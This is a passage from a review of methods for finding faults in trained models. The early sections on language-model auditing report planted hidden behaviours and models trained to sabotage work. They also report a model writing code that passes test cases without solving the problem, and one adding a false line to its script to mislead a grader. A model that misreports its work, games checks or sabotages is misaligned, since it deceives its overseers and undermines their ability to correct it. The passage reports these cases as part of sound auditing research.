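The three best tools were all black-box. How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the team had trained the model. The next table compares the average success rate of the five white-box tools with that of ordinary chat.

| Training that planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
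| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Chats | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Chats | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Averaged across the four groups of models, the white-box tools' gains and losses relative to ordinary chat almost cancel out, but the tools differed widely. Honesty steering scored 13 points below ordinary chat, so the other four must have averaged about three points above ordinary chat. Most of that gain presumably came from activation oracles and confession steering, each of which beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group.

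The sparse autoencoder had one clear success, on a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. With ordinary chat, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. On the same model, it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with assisted prefilling and assisted text completion.

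This model was also one of 12 that the team had used to develop and tune the tools. All 12 came from the groups with weaker training against confession, where white-box tools did best, so some of the gain in those groups may be due to tuning.

None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. The model behaved normally with everyone else, so the agent rarely noticed the behaviour through ordinary chat. Assisted user sampling produced simulated users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

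### From evidence to a diagnosis

A tool can produce relevant evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the full audits with simpler tests, in which they gave a tool's output directly to a language model and asked whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well in the simpler tests did not help the agent in the full audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

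Agents often fail to use a good tool, or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs where unassisted text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The assisted versions did much better partly because the agent no longer had to invent many varied inputs.

A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with Petri identified the concern for animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for ordinary chat, but they did better on a model that gives in to users who are wrong, with 41 successes against 17. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and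 the agents spent their time investigating these false leads.

The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known fault is easier than thinking of the right fault. When given impossible programming problems, one model wrote code that produced the expected answers to the test cases without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue for someone who already knows the fault. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for this kind of cheating. They sometimes misread black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistook this for flattery.

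These results make it hard to judge a white-box tool by its output alone. A feature that looks obvious once the fault is known may be one of hundreds that an auditor has to consider. But a better investigator might do more with the same features. Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve, so AuditBench's low rates for sparse autoencoders partly reflect the agent's ability.

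*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested an audit based on models' behaviour, without interpretability tools. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and included two benign models as controls. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a human auditor who reviewed the results identified all five models correctly within two hours.

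On its own, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly marked the incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were so outnumbered by thousands of conversations with milder oddities that neither the overall report nor the average scores reflected them. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This was an easy case because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, but the audit also included two benign models, which makes it one of the few to test for false alarms.

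### How far planted behaviours resemble natural ones

In AuditBench, the way the team planted a behaviour often mattered more than the tool. Assisted text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours planted with documents when models had weaker training not to confess them, and 82.6% when that training was stronger. For behaviours planted with chats in models that had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse.

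Text completion probably works so well on the first group because those models had learned to write documents about their own behaviour, and may reproduce parts of them when continuing a text. This can reveal a planted fault, but training data seldom includes 40,000 documents describing a natural one. The 2025 game has the same weakness, since the fake Oxford paper described exactly what the auditors needed to find.

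White-box tools may also work better when the behaviour has been planted. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who gave an agent the difference between a model's activations before and after narrow additional training. The agent identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. This is one of the better results for white-box tools, but it implies that narrow training leaves a distinct trace, and a behaviour that emerges gradually from ordinary training may not leave one. To use this method, an auditor would also need a copy of the model from before the fault appeared.

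Other features of the benchmark probably make success easier than in a real audit. The agent was told to find a planted behaviour, and every model had one. It could also make ten predictions, but a developer given ten predictions would still have to find out which were true. The benchmark included no normal model as a control, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have reported a convincing fault in one. The models also kept any odd habits of the original Llama, and the agent got no credit for correctly reporting them.

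### Describing activations in words

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only with features from its fixed list, and in the 2025 game the list had no feature for the crucial idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders to avoid this restriction. These also compress an activation and then try to reconstruct it, but the compressed version is a short text.

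It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under investigation. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important leads to a poor reconstruction, so the verbaliser learns to include it. Nobody has to supply the right answer or ask a particular question. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

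This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be processing internally at the end of a passage. The descriptions still contain many false details. For example, the description of a text about Korean history may mention a source the text never cites. General themes are more reliable than specific details, and claims are more reliable when they recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

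In the 2025 game, agents with this tool could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The autoencoder's training text did not include the fake documents, so the tool could not simply have been trained to detect them. However, it started from a copy of the faulty model, which had learned them.

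This is stronger evidence of discovery than the sparse autoencoders provided, but the researchers trained the tool on a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules of the earlier agent study to credit evidence from inside the model, because they considered the old rules unfair to such evidence. This change makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones. The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agents found, so it mainly helped by explaining habits they had already seen.

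Each activation also takes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to describe, so describing every activation in a conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, in *Introspection Adapters*, train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. They train it on copies of the model with planted behaviours, because they know the right description only for behaviours they planted. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need labelled descriptions, which is an advantage if naturally occurring faults differ from planted ones.

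### What Anthropic found in its own models

In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the model was tested, Anthropic reports that it tried using activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs (which trace how features influence one another and the output) to investigate the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several faults, none of them planted, that were found in that audit and in the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview.

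The most convincing case concerns early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian answer, Russian appeared in the descriptions of the model's activations long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other conversations, each with a different language. This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and the researchers found such examples when they searched the data.

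Here the researchers already knew that something was wrong, because the model was answering in the wrong language. A white-box tool helped them trace the problem to a fault in the training data, which the data independently confirmed.

Another investigation also began with visible behaviour. During automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one example, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the calculator and then relied on its own result, rather than being deliberately deceptive. Attribution graphs supported this account.

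In a more worrying example, Mythos Preview had to complete a task during training without using macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. According to the tool's descriptions, the model's activations represented the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader. The model's written reasoning mentioned none of this. A careful reader of the script could have spotted the false statement without the tool, but would have had less evidence about its purpose.

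This audit also used sparse autoencoders. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Such labels can help auditors choose which conversations to read. But a feature with an alarming label might also activate when a model is only reading about deception, so auditors have to check what the model does.

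White-box tools have a clearer advantage when the output contains no sign of the problem. Auditors want to know whether a model represents a conversation as a test, since it might behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 by describing the activations at 50 random points in each answer. In 10 evaluations, more than 5% of answers had at least one description that referred to a test. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. For comparison, they examined 50 ordinary coding conversations and flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

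As expected, rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged each time, though several of the differences were too small to be reliable. However, the researchers had decided beforehand to look for signs of a test, so this was a search for a suspected problem. The measure could also miss cases that were plain from the text. In a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test less often than the model's own written reasoning did. Even descriptions of words right next to an explicit mention of a test did not show this awareness.

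## Can faults be found without explanation methods?

The most successful tools in AuditBench gave the investigating agent more of the model's text to read, but no information about the model's internals. There is also visible evidence of faults in other models, which may be in the cases they get wrong, their responses to well-chosen inputs, user complaints or training records. An explanation method is worth using only if it finds faults that searches of this evidence would miss.

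### Grouping a model's errors

Slice discovery automates what the radiologist did when she noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no chest drain. The engineer supplies a trained model and some labelled examples that the model did not train on, but doesn't need to say which property might define the slice. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

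1. **Embed the data.** A separate network converts each example into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that similar examples end up close together. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with text and can therefore embed phrases in the same space as pictures.
2. **Cluster the errors.** Domino sorts the examples into groups whose members have similar embeddings, labels and predictions. One group might contain collapsed lungs that the model called healthy.
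3. **Describe the clusters.** Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. From a long list of phrases, it then picks the one that best matches what is left.

In the clustering step, Domino maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^\gamma\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^\gamma$$

where $S_j$ is group $j$, and $z_i$, $y_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the embedding, label and prediction for example $i$. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much the labels and predictions count. At zero, Domino groups the examples by appearance alone, while a very large value sorts them almost entirely by label and prediction.

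For the description step, suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for "bird" and one for "snow". If the average bird is at (1, 0.1) and the average for a group of missed birds is at (1, 0.9), subtracting the first from the second leaves (0, 0.8). This difference matches the phrase "snow" at (0, 1) and not "bird" at (1, 0).

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings that used photographs, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. In each setting the model did worse on a known slice, which was rare in the training data, had more wrong labels than the rest, or broke a correlation between the label and another feature. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top phrase correctly named the slice in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause.

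However, a much simpler method, sorting examples by their label and prediction, beat Domino's clustering on slices caused by a correlation. This is probably because a model that relies on chest drains mostly misses patients without one, so a list of the missed cases is already close to the right slice.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, proposed a method called PlaneSpot. For each class, it compresses the model's activations to two numbers per image, adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third, and clusters the images. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster with 20 errors among 40 images scores $0.5 \times 20 = 10$ and ranks above one with 30 errors among 300 images, which scores $0.1 \times 30 = 3$. People have to describe the clusters themselves.

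To test PlaneSpot and three other methods, Plumb and colleagues planted one to three weak groups in each model by mislabelling the training images in those groups. The table shows the average share of these groups that each method found.

| Method | Artificial images of shapes | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

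All the methods did far worse on photographs, even though the researchers defined success more leniently there. The methods also found a smaller share of the groups when a model had several, partly because they tended to merge different groups into one cluster. On photographs, a narrow group such as "elephants with people" was harder to find than a broad one such as "zebras". Every model had at least one planted group, so these tests don't show what the methods would report about a model without any.

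### Do the clusters lead people to the right fault?

An engineer has to turn a cluster of images into a claim about the model, and the claim may be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with 15 computer science students and a model that recognises everyday objects in photographs, without planting any faults. Each student looked at 12 sets of 20 images and wrote down where the model seemed to do worse, such as "broccoli on pizza". Some sets came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors.

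The researchers then gathered up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy for that object in general. They found enough matching images for 136 of the 180 descriptions. Among these, 73% of the descriptions for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

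A student's description of a Domino or PlaneSpot set was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the images. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these sets. Plumb and colleagues give an example of how a description can fit the images but be wrong. Suppose a model recognises 90% of zebras that appear with people. A method that searches for errors may return only the other 10%, which makes it look as if the model always fails on such pictures. Three students saw each set, and all three described the same group for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot sets.

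This is fairly good evidence for Domino, because the errors occurred naturally and the researchers checked each claim against the model. But the students had no heat maps or other explanations to compare with the clusters, so the study can't show which would have helped more. It does show that checking is worthwhile, since counting errors on a few dozen matching images takes little effort and would have exposed the wrong descriptions.

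Newer work builds a similar check into the search. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts from hypotheses about where a model fails and scores how strongly each object in an image fits each hypothesis. It reports a slice only if errors become consistently more common as the score rises. It is designed for tasks such as object detection, in which a model can also overlook an object or put it in the wrong place. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same problem for language models.

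All these methods need labelled examples that the model gets wrong, so they can miss a shortcut that causes no errors in the test data. The practitioners who began with the bird classifier's table of errors missed such a shortcut. A few images that break the shortcut may not be enough either, since a group of two, like the rarest validation groups in Delzer and Bender, could hardly form a convincing cluster. If test labels are wrong, a cluster of "errors" may consist of correct predictions. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give engineers a false sense of security about slices it has missed.

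### An audit through predictions alone

A tester who can choose a model's inputs doesn't have to rely on the test data to contain a case that reveals a fault. In their November 2026 preprint, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, choose the inputs.

The researchers used data from a large stroke trial, which recorded 25 facts about each patient on entry, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. They trained four types of model, including logistic regression and neural networks, to predict each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They then made three copies of each of these eight clean models and planted one flaw in each copy, which gave 24 faulty models and 32 in total.

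The models express risk as log-odds, where 0 means a 50% risk and −1 means about 27%. Each planted flaw changed the log-odds in one of three ways:

- **An underestimated subgroup.** The flaw subtracts 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half of their field of vision.
- **A reversed risk factor.** If $f(x)$ is the original prediction and $f(x_{\text{ref}})$ is the prediction without the risk factor, the flaw adds $-2(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}}))$. For example, if drowsiness should raise the log-odds from 0.2 to 1.2, the faulty model lowers them to −0.8 instead.
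- **An implausible step.** The flaw adds or subtracts 1 above an arbitrary point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could write code that sent invented patients to the model and returned the predictions, but it could not see the model's weights or any patient's outcome. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 calls to the tool. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the reports before the first run and applied them with a program. They also wrote an audit script specifically to find these three kinds of flaw using only predictions.

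| Planted flaw | Found by GPT-6 Astra | Found by the script |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated subgroup | 24 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |
| Implausible step | 24 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |
| All | 69 of 72 runs (96%) | 24 of 24 models |

The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 24 tests, not 72. With 24 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra missed one flaw, the smallest of the reversals.

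It also reported many other problems. The program could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of them failed, although Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average. The researchers later looked at the 655 failures more closely:

| What the model did | Failed reports | Share of all checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
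| Showed the reported effect on average, but below the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| Showed it for at least 5% of patients | 79 | 7% |
| Did not show it in either of these ways | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failures were therefore real but small features of the models, usually steps. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, so the breakdown is less reliable than the 60% figure. Some of the 164 might also be true for the patients that GPT-6 Astra invented.

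The reports rank the problems in their long lists, but a user who doesn't know whether a model is faulty can't take the top item as a diagnosis. The planted flaw was the first problem listed in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those 21 runs, and in 11 the model did not show it at all.

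### A general auditor against a specialised one

The script found every flaw, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. This is unsurprising, because its designers knew the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors, and used the same measures in the script as in the check. Even so, the first version found none of the planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes, and the designers changed its search method before the audit began.

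GPT-6 Astra almost matched this specialised tool without a search procedure or a list of risk factors. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but the test was not fully open-ended because the required reply format had places only for the three kinds of flaw that Liu and Yang had planted: a subgroup, an effect in the wrong direction, and a step. Liu and Yang acknowledge that they haven't shown what the language model would find without this guidance.

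For these flaws, the specialised script was slightly more reliable and produced far fewer reports to check. The language model's advantage was that nobody had to write a search for each kind of flaw. This experiment leaves open whether the model would also detect a kind that nobody had named, which is the more important question for a general-purpose auditor.

The audit still used some explanation. The script looked for steps in partial dependence, the average prediction at each value of an input, and GPT-6 Astra had to write a simplified formula for each model. Its formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for a formula fitted by an analyst, but they were longer, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42. Access to internals made little difference. For the two clean neural networks, the formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation when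 GPT-6 Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it had only predictions.

Oh and Jin argue that an accurate description of a model can still be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra reported 601 relationships in the clean models that were not on the list of established risk factors. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. After the researchers discarded those that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the rest held. An ordinary statistical search did about as well, with 30% of the relationships it found holding in the later patients.

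The study used one language model, one public dataset and large artificial flaws. It also used tables with 25 clearly named inputs, which makes querying much easier than with images. An auditor can vary only a patient's age, but a photograph has thousands of pixels. The random queries that Bilodeau and colleagues analysed become impractical when many features must change together.

### Reports from users

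A model's users encounter situations that its developers never tested. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking users for failure reports, which are short descriptions of how or why a model went wrong on a particular input. In the paper's example, an airport photo kiosk checks whether travellers are wearing glasses, and travellers can report its mistakes.

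In ordinary software, one bug report may be enough to find and fix the fault. But a model's mistake may be a one-off, so developers need many reports of the same problem before they can call it systematic. Cabrera and colleagues built Deblinder, which places reports with similar content near each other on a map. A developer can look for a pattern in the map, then test it by finding similar images or by altering an image and running the model again.

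Deblinder was tested on a glasses detector with an accuracy of over 99%, using failure reports from online workers. In a study with ten AI practitioners, participants who used Deblinder found consistent failures and evidence to support them. Collecting more training data for the groups they identified improved the model.

Failure reports from users can reveal problems that are missing from the test data, including those caused by changes in conditions since training. But users can recognise a failure only if they understand the input and see the output. A traveller can tell when a model is wrong about whether she is wearing glasses, while a patient usually can't tell whether a model has graded his knee X-ray correctly. Users also have no reason to report a correct answer that depended on a shortcut, and those who enjoy a chatbot's flattery may never complain about it.

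### Faults in code and training settings

Software engineers have developed tools for a different class of fault, mistakes in how a programmer set up the model or its training. Typical examples are the wrong learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), the wrong loss function, too few passes through the data, badly chosen starting weights, and a missing layer. Some tools monitor the training run for symptoms, such as a loss that swings up and down. Neuralint instead checks the program against 23 rules without running it, while DeepFD uses classifiers trained on examples of faulty training runs.

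*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these tools with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on 22 faulty programs. Thirteen had artificial faults, and nine had real faults that programmers had posted on a help site. The table gives recall, the average share of a program's faults that each tool identified. Precision is the average share of a tool's reported faults that were correct.

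| Tool | Precision, original fix | Recall, original fix | Recall, other fixes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

A badly trained model can often be repaired in several ways. For the last column, Kim and colleagues therefore searched for other changes that worked at least as well as the known fix, and counted a tool as correct if it pointed to one of them. Every tool scored better this way, but the specialised tools still missed many faults.

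GPT-4 did best by a wide margin, though the comparison may overstate its advantage. It gave an average of 6.5 suggestions per program, many of them general advice, and one of the researchers matched them to fault types by hand. Its training data may also have included the help site's posts. On the real faults, its recall for the original fix was only 0.62. Every program in the test was faulty, so the study doesn't show how many faults the tools would report in a correct program.

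Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can have faults that produce none of the usual symptoms. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a popular software library. A function merged three layers into one but left the old layers in place. When developers tried to adapt the model, the software changed the old layers, which no longer affected the output. The program ran without errors and the loss fell, but the model's behaviour did not change.

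DEFault++, a tool by Jahan and colleagues, measures how each part of a transformer behaves during training. It first checks for a fault, then identifies the faulty part and the likely cause. They trained and tested it on 5,556 labelled runs, with faults from 12 categories. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.83 and 0.91 for detecting a fault. In a study with 21 developers, the share of correct repairs rose from 57.1% without the tool to 83.3% with it.

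These results are encouraging for implementation faults, but DEFault++ is still a purpose-specific tool because its diagnoses come from a fixed list of categories. Kim and colleagues left out faults created by removing training data or adding noise to it, because the tools they compared are not meant to find such faults. A network can train smoothly on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow, even though it may be learning to identify wolves by the snow.

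### A shortcut with no exceptions

The table combines the test results with inferences from the information each approach uses. "Gap" marks a combination that none of these studies tested.

| Fault | Slice discovery | Queries by a language model | User reports | Tools for code and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group on which the model does badly | Partial success | Success on planted subgroups in tables | Promising in a small study | Outside their scope |
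| Shortcut that holds in all the test data | Out of reach | Gap; possible if the auditor varies the right feature | Only after it fails in use | Outside their scope |
| Wrong training settings or faulty code | Only if the errors form a group | Gap | Symptoms only | Partial success; better for faults in known categories |
| Backdoor whose trigger is not in the test data | Out of reach | Gap | Only if a user happens on the trigger | Outside their scope |

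Suppose a hospital tag appears on every X-ray with arthritis and on no others, in both the training and the test data. The model can score perfectly by using the tag, so there are no errors to cluster, and users see nothing wrong until the model is used at a hospital with different tags. An engineer could expose the fault immediately by pasting the tag onto an X-ray of a healthy knee, but she would first have to suspect that the tag matters.

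A heat map might give her the idea, because it can highlight the tag on an image the model classifies correctly. She would still need the pasting test to confirm it.

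## How should a fault-finding method be tested?

Most of the usual tests of explanation methods measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation agrees with what the model computes. The engineer could not learn from these tests how likely a heat map is to make her suspect the tag.

### Tests of faithfulness

Pixel flipping removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, a few at a time, and records the model's output after each step. According to *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Saliency Visualizations with Gradual Extrapolation* (2021), a faster fall in the output means a more faithful explanation. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) applied the idea to regions of an image and summarised the fall in a single number.

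A photograph with many pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, so a model's output may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a network trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

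In the remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test, the tester replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Removing the pixels ranked highest by a good explanation should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the scores before averaging them did much better.

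Retraining solves one problem, but it tests a new network trained on different images, so it can't show an engineer what the original model uses. Suppose the original model relies on the hospital tag and a heat map correctly highlights it. Once the tag is gone from every image, the new network may learn to recognise narrowed joints and be just as accurate, in which case the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, and they suggest removing different amounts of each image to see when the drop appears.

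Some maps also get better ROAR scores because of their shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph without using the model. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one solid block. Blurring a heat map cannot add information about the model, but it makes the removed areas more like blocks, and it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

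Passing the weight-resetting test doesn't show that a method can reveal other faults. Plain gradients pass, but they highlighted the hospital tag in both normal and faulty models. The result can also depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

### When the measures disagree

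Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's output when only the highlighted features remain, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those features are deleted, so a high value is good. The third measure, infidelity, tests whether the importance scores $\phi$ predict how the output $s$ changes when the input $x$ changes by random amounts $I$:

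$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

For example, suppose a model gives arthritis a probability of 0.9 if it detects either the tag or a narrowed joint, and 0.1 otherwise. An X-ray shows both, and an explanation highlights only the tag. Keeping only the tag leaves the output at 0.9, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect score. Deleting the tag also leaves the output at 0.9, because the joint is still visible. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0, no better than for an explanation that highlights nothing.

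Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use has to justify the choice of measure. Sufficiency suits an engineer who wants to know whether the tag alone can trigger a diagnosis. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

Even an explanation that did well on every measure could fail to expose a fault. A perfectly faithful map of an untagged X-ray will not show the tag. A map can also be accurate about a suppressor variable that does no harm, or about a mislabelled dog whose label nobody has checked. These measures don't test the choice of input or whether a person can interpret the result, so they are useful for rejecting bad methods but provide little evidence of how well a method finds faults.

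### Testing explanations in use

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a common three-level classification of tests for explanation methods. Functionally grounded tests use a formula and no people. Human-grounded tests give people, often non-experts, a simplified task. Application-grounded tests observe experts doing real work. The paper cites a review of 381 papers on explanation methods, only 5% of which explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in depth.

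The choice of task matters as much as whether people take part. In a survey that Stefanowski reports, 148 respondents chose the best explanations for photographs of animals. Their choices sometimes correlated with the features they expected to matter, such as a tiger's stripes. Such preferences are a poor guide for fault finding, because the explanation that reveals a fault often highlights something unexpected.

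Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend measuring how well people perform a task instead of how much they trust the model. All participants do the same task, but a randomly chosen group does it without explanations. In one debugging task they propose, researchers first agree on why a model made each of a set of mistakes, and participants then try to identify those reasons. If the group with explanations does no better, the study gives no evidence that the explanations help. Davis and colleagues also suggest measuring how well people and the model each do alone, in case it is best to use only one of them.

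### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so most test only a few explanation methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, which use a neural network, called the agent, to choose the methods worth testing on people.

One of their tests concerns missing values. The models predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. In the faulty datasets, some high earners' ages have been replaced with the average age of 38, as if the real ages were missing. To train the agent, the researchers proceed as follows:

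1. They draw many samples from the original data and, with a probability of one half, plant the fault in each.
2. They train a separate income model on each sample and compute explanations for a set of people.
3. They give the agent the people's details, the model's predictions and the explanations, along with the right answer, which is whether the sample contains the fault.
4. They test the agent on new samples without giving it the answer.

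They repeat this for each explanation method, and once with predictions alone. For the study with people, 80 online workers, 20 for each type of information, practised on 15 examples with feedback and then judged another 15. They saw charts that combined the results for 1,000 cases. (A GAM, or generalised additive model, adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its explanation comes directly from the model.)

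| Information | Agent, 10 cases | Agent, 1,000 cases | People, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 84.0% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 87.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 56.9% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 57.4% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agent and the people both did best with SHAP and GAM, and people were significantly more accurate with either method than with LIME or predictions alone. The agreement held on two other tasks, predicting a model's output and predicting whether raising one feature would raise the output. But the agent's accuracy was a poor guide to people's accuracy. With SHAP, the agent made no mistakes, while people were wrong about a third of the time. The GAM result also reflects a different type of income model from the one SHAP and LIME explained.

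The fault was harder to detect when it affected fewer people. When the researchers altered the ages of only 5% of the high earners, the agent's accuracy with 1,000 cases fell to 81% with SHAP and 59% with GAM.

SimEvals are a sensible way to rule out unhelpful methods before a study with people, and their use of clean datasets is a strength. But the agent trains on labelled examples of the fault it will have to find, as Cardozo and colleagues' classifier did, so the test measures whether an explanation contains enough information to recognise a known fault. To get closer to testing whether the agent can discover an unfamiliar fault, the researchers could train it on missing values and test it on redundant features, another fault they studied.

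### A collection of verified faulty models

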